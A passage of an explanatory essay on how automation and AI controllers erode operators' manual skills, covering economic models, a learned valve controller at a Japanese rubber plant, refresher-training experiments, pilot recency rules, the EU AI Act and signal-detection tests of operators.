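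An organisation has even less incentive to maintain skill if other people suffer some of the harm. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears 30 percent of the harm detects only 23 percent of errors at the start of an interruption, compared with 50 percent for one that bears all of it.

A rule could require organisations to always keep a minimum level of skill, such as enough to detect half of all errors without the checker. With the two weaker checkers this adds no cost, because the organisation would keep that much skill anyway. With the strongest, it raises the cost per period by about 15 percent, from 0.701 to 0.807, which is still well below the 1.203 with the middle checker. In this illustration, the savings from better automation more than cover the cost of keeping people able to work without it, but the organisation has no reason to spend them that way unless somebody requires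 it.

Staff can also be more cautious while the checker is down. If they reject 20 percent of sound work instead of 5 percent, detection with the least skilled staff rises from 21.5 to 50.6 percent. Being more cautious needs no training, but the extra rejections take time and money.

### How large a reserve has to be

An organisation might plan to retrain people once the automation fails. Gan and Gan show why this leaves a gap. Suppose staff need a skill of 1 to do the work safely, 10 percent of their skill fades each period, and new training first has an effect four periods after the failure. They have to make the present decision and the next three with the skill they already have. If they start at exactly 1, they fall to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.729. To have 1 left at the fourth decision, they need to start with

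1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

or 37 percent more than the work requires. In general, if a fraction *q* of skill survives each period and training takes *L* periods to count, the starting skill must be 1/*q*^(*L* − 1) times the requirement. This uses the same kind of constant decay as the earlier model of practice.

The reserve needed is sensitive to both the loss rate and the training time. At a loss of 15 percent a period, the rate used in the table of checkers, the reserve rises to 1.63. With a 10 percent loss and twelve periods of training, it is 3.19. The organisation needs a smaller reserve if trainees are already due to finish during the interruption, or if people regain skill by doing the work.

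The reserve follows from the assumed rates of loss and retraining, whatever the organisation's motives. The result about better checkers depends on more assumptions, including that human skill and the checker supply independent evidence about the same errors. If people and the checker tend to miss the same errors, adding their strengths overstates what they achieve together. If the checker produces information that only experts can interpret, a better checker could make expertise more valuable. Even within the model, the result can reverse if the checker is weak and staff are allowed to reject less than about 2.3 percent of sound work.

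The model also assumes that everyone knows when the checker has failed, and that errors are no more common during a failure. A system change could both disable the checker and introduce errors, which would make the reserve more valuable than it is in the model. Gan and Gan chose the figures to illustrate the mechanism, so the 21.5 percent isn't a forecast for any real workplace. They also leave out automation bias and lost situation awareness. In practice, fairly inexpensive training could replace the lost work, and the predicted drop might then never appear.

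### Capability and reliability

Singh and colleagues model a similar choice, in which a company decides how much of a task to give to a worker who does it less well than an AI system. Involving the worker lowers output today but builds skill for later. They separate the system's capability, which is how good its output is when it works, from its reliability, which is how often it works.

The distinction between capability and reliability explains a difference between the two papers. In Gan and Gan's model, people and the checker look for the same errors at the same time, so a more capable checker directly reduces the value of skill. In the basic version of Singh and colleagues' model, the company needs the worker's skill only when the AI fails. Greater reliability makes those failures rarer, but greater capability doesn't. Reliability has the same effect in the plant example. With the old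 automation, raising the recovery rate by one percentage point prevents one accident in 100,000 runs. With automation that fails a tenth as often, it prevents one in a million. If the practice costs the same, each accident prevented costs ten times as much.

The two models fit different jobs. A reviewer who reads code alongside an automated checker is closer to the first, and an operator who adjusts the cooling valve only when the controller stops is closer to the second.

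In Singh and colleagues' model, greater reliability doesn't always reduce practice. Workers learn most from a system that mostly works but sometimes fails, so a company may involve them most at some intermediate level of reliability. A company whose workers can't leave also concentrates practice on the least skilled, who have the most to learn. If workers can change jobs and employers can't compete on pay, employers may attract them by offering jobs that build skill, which favours the more skilled. But if workers respond only weakly to such offers, companies invest less in skill than they would if nobody could leave, because a rival may get the benefit. These are theoretical results from a two-period model, and they don't establish which case describes real plants.

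Singh and colleagues also describe a 2025 model by Bastani and Cachon in which better AI makes human vigilance too expensive. As a simplified example, suppose an operator will make a careful check only if it earns at least $1 on average, and the company pays only for faults found. The bonus for finding a fault then has to be $1,000 if one check in 1,000 finds one, and $10,000 if one in 10,000 does. In Bastani and Cachon's model, a company may therefore prefer a less reliable system. It could make more sense to stop depending on the operator's vigilance altogether.

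### Designs that need no human rescue

As Gan and Gan acknowledge, an organisation may need little or no human reserve if it can safely delay a decision, suspend the service, check by a second means or get expert help in time. An automatic trip, a relief valve or a driverless car's roadside stop can protect physical systems in a similar way.

Such a safeguard can matter more than the operator's skill. The plant with only slightly better automation has five failures in 10,000 runs. If its operators can no longer recover any of them, but it has an independent trip that fails one time in 100, it will have 0.05 accidents in 10,000 runs, a twentieth of the original rate. Practised operators with the old automation and the same trip would do better, at 0.01. But the difference is then four accidents in a million runs, and a company might reduce risk more cheaply by adding another safeguard than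 by restoring everyone's skill.

As with the earlier layers of protection, that calculation assumes the trip fails independently of the automation. If 5 percent of the automation's failures also disable the trip, for example because both use the same faulty thermometer, accidents rise about sixfold, to 0.3 in 10,000 runs.

When the main controller is an AI system, designers can make the safeguard independent by leaving AI out of it. Sharma and Pursiainen cite a 2024 technical report from the standards bodies ISO and IEC on using non-AI safety functions with AI-controlled equipment. An engineer can read and test the rule "close the feed valve at 170 °C", and retraining the controller does not change it.

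An automatic stop can still miss a hidden departure from the operating envelope, and stopping can itself be dangerous, for example if a car halts in a motorway lane. If designers make an automatic stop more sensitive so that it catches more real faults, it will usually also stop the plant more often when nothing is wrong, and each stop leads to another risky start-up.

Some systems cannot reach a safe state quickly. An airliner over the ocean may be hours from a runway, and somebody or something has to fly it until it lands. A large nuclear reactor can stop its chain reaction in seconds but still gives off tens of megawatts of heat an hour later, so it needs cooling long after the shutdown, as the reactors at Fukushima did. A patient under anaesthetic still needs to breathe if the ventilator fails. Cutting off the supply on a power grid protects the equipment but leaves people without electricity.

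Designers can add backups in these cases too, such as a second autopilot or a spare ventilator, and these may keep working until the flight or operation is over. If they don't, a person has to control the system until it is safe. How long that takes determines how much skill the person must already have, because there is no time to train them after the failure.

People and automation can also divide the work on the same system according to speed. Sharma and Pursiainen would leave the balancing of electrical loads within milliseconds entirely to automation, because people are too slow to help. When the supply is being restored after a failure, they want a person to approve each consequential step before the system takes it. Practice at restoration could therefore be essential for grid operators, but they would gain nothing from practising how to stop a cascade of failures by hand.

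### A learned controller at a chemical plant

ENEOS Materials, a synthetic rubber maker, has used a learned controller with this kind of separate protection at its plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, since 2022. A distillation column there purifies butadiene, one of the company's raw materials. The liquid in the column has to stay at a steady level, or the quality suffers and the process wastes steam, but changes in the weather disturb it. According to *"A world's first" is now routine*, an undated account by Yokogawa, which supplied the controller, neither the plant's ordinary control system nor its more advanced automation could manage two key valves well enough. Operators worked them by hand and often had to intervene.

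Yokogawa and Japan's Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which learns by trying actions and scoring the results. It first trained on a simulator of the plant. Operators then entered its suggested valve settings by hand, so that staff could evaluate and refine it before it controlled the valves. It ran them directly for 35 days in January and February 2022, and an improved version started that April, after a maintenance shutdown. On 30 March 2023, after almost a year of operation, Yokogawa (2023) and ENEOS Materials announced its official adoption.

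According to the undated account, written after that announcement, the controller was still in routine use. The account reports a 40 percent reduction in steam use and a liquid level kept within 5 percent of its target, which staff wanted to narrow to about 2 percent. Yokogawa sells the system and interviewed a satisfied customer, so the account is better evidence that the plant kept using the controller than that nothing went wrong.

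The plant's staff said they had not worried about the AI, because they had safety instrumentation and "we can simply stop the AI and go back to normal DCS operation" (the DCS, or distributed control system, is the plant's ordinary controls). The safety instrumentation can prevent dangerous conditions however well anyone works the valves, if it is independent and has the right limits. But normal operation meant working these valves by hand. To keep the plant producing if the AI fails, operators need the skill that the AI has stopped them from practising.

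The most likely harm from skill erosion here is therefore lost production, wasted steam or poor-quality butadiene. An accident would also require the safety instrumentation to fail or to miss the problem. Neither the size nor the probability of these losses is public. The account omits how often the controller has failed, how often operators have stopped it, and how well they now control the column without it. If the plant has used the controller continuously since April 2022, some operators will have gone more than four years without regularly working the valves, longer than almost all the gaps in the retention studies.

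A member of staff put the controller's reliability at 100 percent. A first year without a failure would be weak support for that claim, because a controller that failed every four months on average would still have about a one in 20 chance of getting through a year without one. Showing that failures have become rare also takes much longer than measuring savings in steam, so a company will usually know the benefits of a new controller well before it knows the risks.

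During the 35-day trial, the operators phoned a member of staff several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Later they felt comfortable letting it run, but they may have learned that the unfamiliar moves were sound or simply become used to them. Staff said that people could gain know-how by watching the AI, which is plausible if that means understanding the column better. But they also said that a person can't operate both valves at once as the AI does, so an operator who takes over needs a separate manual method.

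Other plants are adopting the technology. At the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several AI agents using the same algorithm control the unit that removes acid gases. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* reports that the plant's safety and interlock functions remained intact and that operators intervene by hand much less often. The article treats this as a benefit, and it probably is one for production, but it also gives operators less practice.

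Yokogawa has sold AI control as a standard function of CENTUM, its main plant control system, since 19 November 2026, according to its *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), which AI agents wrote and Le Fil IA published without human review, reports that the algorithm is the one used at Yokkaichi and that operators follow the AI from their usual console, as they would any ordinary control loop. At Yokkaichi, people who had run the column by hand could judge the controller's moves and take back control of the valves. A new plant that starts up with AI control will have no such people unless it hires or trains them.

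## What keeps operators able to take over?

A company that hires or trains people to run an automated plant by hand also has to keep them in practice, because their daily work no longer gives them enough. It can give them some manual work on shift, send them to a simulator, run short refreshers, or design displays that keep them informed. These remedies differ in cost, and each helps with a different part of a takeover.

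### Working by hand on an ordinary day

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. If a company finds that idea laughable, she wrote, it has to provide simulator practice instead.

The direct cost of manual practice can be small. The AI controller at the Yokkaichi rubber plant reportedly cut steam use by 40 percent. If operators there worked the valves themselves for 15 minutes of each eight-hour shift, and used steam at the pre-AI rate during that time, the plant would lose one thirty-second of that saving. Product quality might suffer more, because a distillation column takes time to settle after each switch between AI and manual control.

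The best evidence for manual practice is that pilots with more recent practice flew more accurately in Ebbatson's experiment and *Flying the Needles*. But neither study assigned pilots different amounts of practice, so the results don't show how much a pilot would improve if the airline required more. Manual work in ordinary conditions also teaches operators only how to handle those conditions.

Company policy often discourages manual work. Rosenkrans (2012), in *Top-Level Automation*, reports a complaint from a pilots' safety forum that airlines rely on crews to handle malfunctions by hand, yet normally make them use automation from take-off until a few minutes before landing. Mike Carriker, a chief pilot at Boeing, told the forum that airlines should encourage pilots to fly manually, so that when the automation drops out they recognise the situation and know how the aircraft flies.

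### Giving a task back at set times

Automation can also return a task to the operator on a schedule. In a 1996 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, people in a flight simulation monitored an automated engine task while doing two other tasks. Some did the engine task themselves for ten minutes in the middle. Once it was automatic again, they detected more of the automation's failures than those who had monitored it throughout. This suggests that returning a task reduces complacency, but the experiment lasted only about an hour and a half, so it provides little evidence about keeping a skill for years.

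Scheduling a return to manual control is different from staging a failure. Bainbridge warns against deliberately making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they will stop trusting it. She cites a study in which people did worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

The timing of a handover also matters, because an operator who gets a task back during an upset has more to do when there is least time. For the heated vessel, the controller could hand over the cooling valve at a quiet hour and take it back if the temperature left its normal range of 145 to 155 °C. The operator would get real feedback on gain and timing, with the alarm and the trip still in place.

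### Displays that show what the automation is doing

A display showing a week of cooling-valve positions next to the temperature would have helped Ingrid, the well-practised operator who didn't know that the cooling pipes were partly blocked. She would have seen in seconds that the controller was opening the valve further every day. Bainbridge would also have the automation monitor for unusual movements like this. She thinks automatic systems should fail obviously instead of getting gradually worse.

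She doubts that displays can help much with monitoring, though, since a computer that can work out the correct values to show could check them itself. Operators who are used to computer displays may also struggle if they lose them in an emergency, as control-room staff in Ukraine did when attackers wiped their computers. She calls it ironic but sensible to suggest wiring the main instruments directly and leaving the detail to software.

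Displays cost money mainly at the design stage, and they take no time away from the job. But they can't restore the feel for the valve that Karim had lost, and they don't reliably correct automation bias. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review which found that even experts miss problems when an imperfect aid fails to flag them, and follow its advice when it is wrong. The review also found that training and instructions hadn't prevented these errors.

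### Half an hour of practice a week later

Refreshers have the best experimental support of these remedies. In *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, Frank and Kluge (2018) compared three kinds of refresher on a simulated waste-water plant. They recruited 240 engineering students, 80 for each of three start-up procedures, and analysed the 226 who reached the required standard in training.

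The first procedure had 13 steps in a fixed order, with a limit of three minutes. The second added one of two endings, depending on the temperature in the plant. In the third, students had to keep adjusting another part of the plant while they carried out the 13 steps. In all three they also had to report the level of a tank every 50 seconds.

Everyone trained for two hours in the first week. In the second week, students in three of the four groups came back for about half an hour:

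- The practice group started the plant four times and could use the manual.
- The skill-test group started it once, each student alone with the experimenter, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on them.
- The symbolic-rehearsal group did exercises on a computer without running the plant, such as putting steps in order and finding errors in a sequence.

The control group had no refresher. In the third week, everyone started the plant without help. The paper is inconsistent about whether this was one or two weeks after the refresher. The table gives the average share of possible mistakes that students made on their first attempt.

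| Procedure | Practice | Skill test | Symbolic rehearsal | No refresher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 26% | 39% | 42% | 53% |
| Ending depends on conditions | 35% | 60% | 60% | 67% |
| Two sequences at once | 35% | 48% | 43% | 64% |

Across the three procedures, students who had a refresher made significantly fewer mistakes than those who didn't (p < 0.001), and practice worked better than the skill test (p = 0.001). The benefit was least certain for the procedure with two endings, where the refreshers combined didn't significantly reduce mistakes. In that procedure, students averaged less than a litre of purified gas after symbolic rehearsal, compared with 106 litres after practice and 160 after the skill test. Studying the steps evidently didn't prepare them to choose the right ending and carry it out in time.

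The results overstate how much students forgot. With the fixed procedure, the control group's mistakes rose from 11 percent at the end of training to 53 percent. But the 11 percent comes from each student's best attempt out of four, and the 53 percent from a single first attempt.

Frank and Kluge conclude that the skill test may be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time than practice, but they report about 30 minutes for each. They also ran practice sessions for four students at a time and skill tests for one, so practice took less experimenter time per student. It also led to fewer mistakes. However, students in the practice group started the plant four times instead of once, so the amount of practice may matter more than the type.

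An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Counteracting skill decay* (2014), reports a similar pattern in two experiments with 68 participants each. Practising or demonstrating the start-up preserved the skill. Symbolic rehearsal and a test of procedural knowledge preserved the knowledge, but the skill declined moderately. Operators whose refresher training is a written quiz may therefore be able to describe an emergency shutdown better than they can perform one.

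Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (2019), in *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*, put some students under stress before the final start-up. These students had to give a mock job interview and count backwards in steps of 17 in front of a camera and two unresponsive people in white coats. A refresher improved performance among the 76 students analysed. Stress didn't reduce the amount of gas students produced, but it made them worse at reporting the tank level. Similarly, an operator restarting a plant in front of anxious managers might complete the procedure but miss a second fault elsewhere.

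All these students were novices, and the longest gap was a few weeks, so the experiments can't show how often operators with ten years' experience need refreshers. Tatel found an average half-life for accuracy of about six and a half months, far shorter than the three years US law allows between refreshers in chemical plants.

*What should I do now?* describes two small field experiments at chemical companies. In one, 24 trainee technicians practised emergencies in virtual reality and made fewer errors and responded faster. In the other, 45 people did short teamwork exercises on the job and then used those skills more. Like the students, the technicians were still learning the work, so the results provide little evidence about experienced operators whose skills have declined.

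### Faults that nobody can rehearse

Refresher training works for existing procedures. Bainbridge points out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and that engineers may not know how the plant would behave during a predictable fault that has never happened. She concludes that training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies instead of specific responses. Trainers can still give operators experience of rare events by using faults that the trainers know about but the operators don't.

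Until someone discovered the impurity that makes the mixture in the vessel decompose at 155 °C, no trainer could put it in a simulator. But operators can learn to compare two independent measurements, check whether the heat leaving the vessel matches what the reaction should produce, ask what changed recently, and make the plant safer before looking for the cause. Trainers can have them practice this approach with a different hidden fault each time.

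Some of this practice is cheap. Bainbridge thought a very primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, and that pictures were enough to teach operators to recognise faults from steady readings. If a fault shows only in how readings change, operators need a simulator that shows those changes. Training them to react quickly and accurately requires an expensive simulator that closely reproduces the real plant. She thought automation should handle failures that need a response within a few seconds.

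A thoroughly practised response can give crews time to work out what is wrong. Airbus's procedure for unreliable airspeed began with such a response, but the Air France co-pilots, who had practised it, did not use it in the real emergency.

Steve Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams had found the same weakness in an experiment with 18 working Boeing 747 pilots, published in 2013. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a news release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes it. The researchers first gave the pilots emergencies in the form they knew from training, and all 18 responded correctly. When the researchers presented the same emergencies in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors. Geven attributed this to training drills, in which pilots know what is coming and so never have to recognise it.

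An unfamiliar version of an emergency may also be harder, with less obvious signs or more happening at once, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of predictable training. It does show that a pilot's perfect score on a familiar drill poorly predicts what that pilot will do in a real emergency.

Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues (2018) tested the remedy more directly in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*. They used a simulated aircraft that was largely unfamiliar to the pilots, so that earlier experience would help less. Ten pilots practised handling control problems that varied and came without warning, while another group practised in a predictable way. Both groups then faced a surprise that required applying what they had learned to a new situation. The first group used the throttle and their airspeed more effectively, according to PsyPost (2018).

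A Delft thesis that appears to describe the same experiment, *Using Unpredictability and Variety in Pilot Training to Improve Performance*, reports half an hour of flight time per group for the training. Surprisingly, this short practice made a difference. But with about ten pilots in each group, an experiment will usually detect only a large effect, around 1.3 standard deviations or more. The experiment also doesn't show whether the advantage lasts until a pilot's next session months later.

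Practice can do harm if it teaches the wrong response. In February 2009, a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, after the captain repeatedly pulled the nose up in a stall. Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck* connects this with his training, which had aimed to maintain level flight. To recover from a stall, a pilot has to lower the nose, which usually means losing height. Simulator instructors who reward pilots for holding altitude therefore train them to delay recovery.

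Other trainers have tried to teach crews how to cope with surprise itself. The Dutch research centre NLR and the airline KLM developed a simple technique for the European aviation regulator EASA that crews can use in any unexpected situation. *Startle Effect Management*, by Field, Boland and colleagues, describes the technique and a training session. David Woods, who studies how complex systems fail, wants practice to include events that trigger one another. He told the forum Rosenkrans covered that researchers had been recommending this since the mid-1990s and that the industry still hadn't taken it seriously.

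Limited training time is one likely reason. Each airline's total training time is essentially fixed, according to slides from a NASA project on emergency training. An hour spent practising surprises therefore replaces an hour of something else, often a manoeuvre that pilots must perform to pass a check.

### What the remedies cost

To compare costs, take an operator who works 225 eight-hour shifts a year. The schedules below are invented.

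| Remedy | Schedule | Hours a year | Other costs | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control on shift | 15 minutes a shift | 56 | Less efficient running | Pilots with recent practice fly better, but nobody assigned the practice |
| Short refreshers | 30 minutes a month | 6 | A simple simulator | Randomised experiments on students over a few weeks |
| Varied, unannounced faults | Two days a year | 16 | Cover for shifts, instructors, perhaps a high-fidelity simulator | One small experiment on pilots |
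| Better displays | None | 0 | Design work | Mostly argument and accident investigations |

Short refreshers look like the best value for a known procedure such as an emergency shutdown. Manual control takes the most hours, but the company is already paying for them, and it is the only one of the four that lets operators practice gain and timing on the real plant. Simulators can replace some of that practice. Gan and Gan cite medical research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. They add that a company has to check, task by task, whether its exercises cover the range of cases people would meet in routine work.

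Bainbridge's final irony is that operators at plants with the most successful automation may need the most training, because they rarely have to step in and so get the least experience on the job. Managers at these plants can also find it hardest to justify paying for that training.

### Rules that count recent work

In some industries, regulators rather than employers decide how much practice operators must get. Gan and Gan describe the recency requirements for US reactor operators and airline pilots. The table compares these with the rule for chemical plants, which has no recency requirement.

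| | Recent work required | What happens otherwise | Other practice or tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor operators | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter | 40 hours of supervised shift work before returning | Annual operating test and annual practice of specified abnormal events |
| Airline pilots | Three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within 90 days | The pilot may not serve until requalified | Regular training and checks |
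| Chemical plant operators | None | Nothing | Refresher training at least every three years |

The reactor rule looks much stricter because it requires 56 or 60 hours a quarter, but an operator can meet it with uneventful shifts in which the automation controls the plant. The rule ensures that operators know the plant's current equipment and usual behavior, while the annual practice of abnormal events does more for the skills they would need to take over.

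The US rule for pilots requires a specific action, landing, but only three times in 90 days. A pilot can meet this minimum while leaving nearly all the rest of the flying to the autopilot. The long-haul captains whom Haslbeck and colleagues tested had been landing about ten times in 90 days, and a quarter of them still broke a licensing limit.

In 2013, as Gan and Gan recount, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to include manual flying in both ordinary flights and training. It cited an increase in manual handling errors and reasoned that continuous use of automation doesn't reinforce manual skills. Later that year, a working group of government and industry also recommended that airlines give pilots opportunities to practise flying manually.

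Three years later, the Inspector General of the Department of Transportation, who audits the FAA, reported that it had no system for making sure that pilots who learned to work with automation could still fly well by hand. The FAA also wasn't well placed to find out how often pilots flew manually. Because it wasn't measuring this, it couldn't tell whether airlines had followed its advice to have pilots fly manually more often.

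The FAA has since done more, mainly on training. A 2013 rule, issued after the Colgan crash, requires simulator training in full stalls and in flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings, which the Air France crew had lost. Airlines had to comply by March 2019. In 2022 the FAA published an advisory circular, *Flightpath Management*, which recommends that airlines adopt policies and training for manual flight. Airlines don't have to follow it, and US law still sets no minimum amount of manual flying in ordinary service.

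### What the EU's AI Act requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act (2024), which applies to many industries, deals with human oversight in two articles. Article 14 requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water.

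Neither duty applies yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act itself lists, such as electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery.

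Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how overseers are to stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify that they can still cope when an automated component is unavailable. Suppose a grid company trains an engineer in 2027 to restore the supply without its AI system, and she then supervises the system for five years without practicing this. She has the training and the authority, but her skill may have faded too much for her to be competent, and no provision requires the company to check.

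A regulator could reasonably read "necessary competence" as something an overseer must have every day, not only at the end of a course. The company would then need to know what level is necessary and how to measure it. The reactor and airline rules at least set a number that an inspector can check in a logbook, although that number measures work done rather than ability.

### Testing people with planted faults

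A company can directly measure how well operators find faults by testing them with the automated checker turned off. It mixes known faults into a set of normal cases and asks operators which cases are faulty. The test can use recorded plant data or a simulator, so the company doesn't have to tamper with a live system that operators need to trust.

Counting the faults they find isn't enough, because an operator who calls every case faulty will find them all. The test also has to count false alarms, which are normal cases that the operator calls faulty. A standard measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), combines the two:

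d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of faults the operator finds. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645. An operator who finds 50 percent of faults with 5 percent false alarms therefore has

d′ = 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645.

An operator who calls half the cases faulty at random will also find about 50 percent of the faults, but will wrongly flag about 50 percent of the sound cases, so d′ is zero. The first operator just meets the minimum in Gan and Gan's reserve model, detecting half of all errors without the checker.

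d′ helps separate a loss of skill from a change in caution. Suppose an operator finds 70 percent of faults with 5 percent false alarms one year, and 50 percent with 1.5 percent false alarms the next. d′ is 2.17 in both years, so the operator finds fewer faults because they have become more reluctant to raise the alarm, not because they are worse at distinguishing faults from normal operation. A conversation about when to raise the alarm would probably help more than refresher training.

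The rarer faults are, the more false alarms an operator raises for each fault caught. If one batch in 1,000 is faulty, an operator who catches 50 percent of faulty batches and wrongly stops 5 percent of good ones will stop about 100 good batches for every faulty one caught. If a manager responds to a missed fault by telling everyone to be more suspicious, false alarms may soon keep the plant stopped most of the time.

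A single test measures an operator's d′ only roughly. If an operator finds 10 of 20 planted faults and wrongly flags 5 of 100 normal cases, the true d′ could plausibly lie between about 1.0 and 2.3. With 100 faults and 500 normal cases, at the same rates, the range narrows to about 1.3 to 2.0. A plant would need several sessions to judge one person, though it could judge a whole shift sooner.

Companies often test operators at the end of a refresher course, which shows how well the course worked but hides how much skill they had lost before it. A company that wants to know whether its operators could have taken over last week has to test them before the refresher and use their first attempt. Even then, people who know they are being tested will look harder than they would on a quiet night, and d′ doesn't correct for that.

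Gan and Gan note that running similar cases with the checker on can reveal other problems. Suppose operators find 50 percent of a certain kind of fault when they work alone, but only 30 percent when the checker is running and has failed to flag it. They still have the skill, but automation bias is keeping them from using it. If the checker misses planted faults that it used to catch, it has failed without anyone noticing. This kind of test could have helped investigate the fall in detection at the Polish colonoscopy centres, by having endoscopists judge the same recorded examinations before and after AI arrived.

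These tests measure only whether a person notices that something is wrong, so Karim would have passed one. To detect that he had lost his feel for the valve, the company would have to make him control the temperature by hand in a simulator and record how far it swung before it settled.
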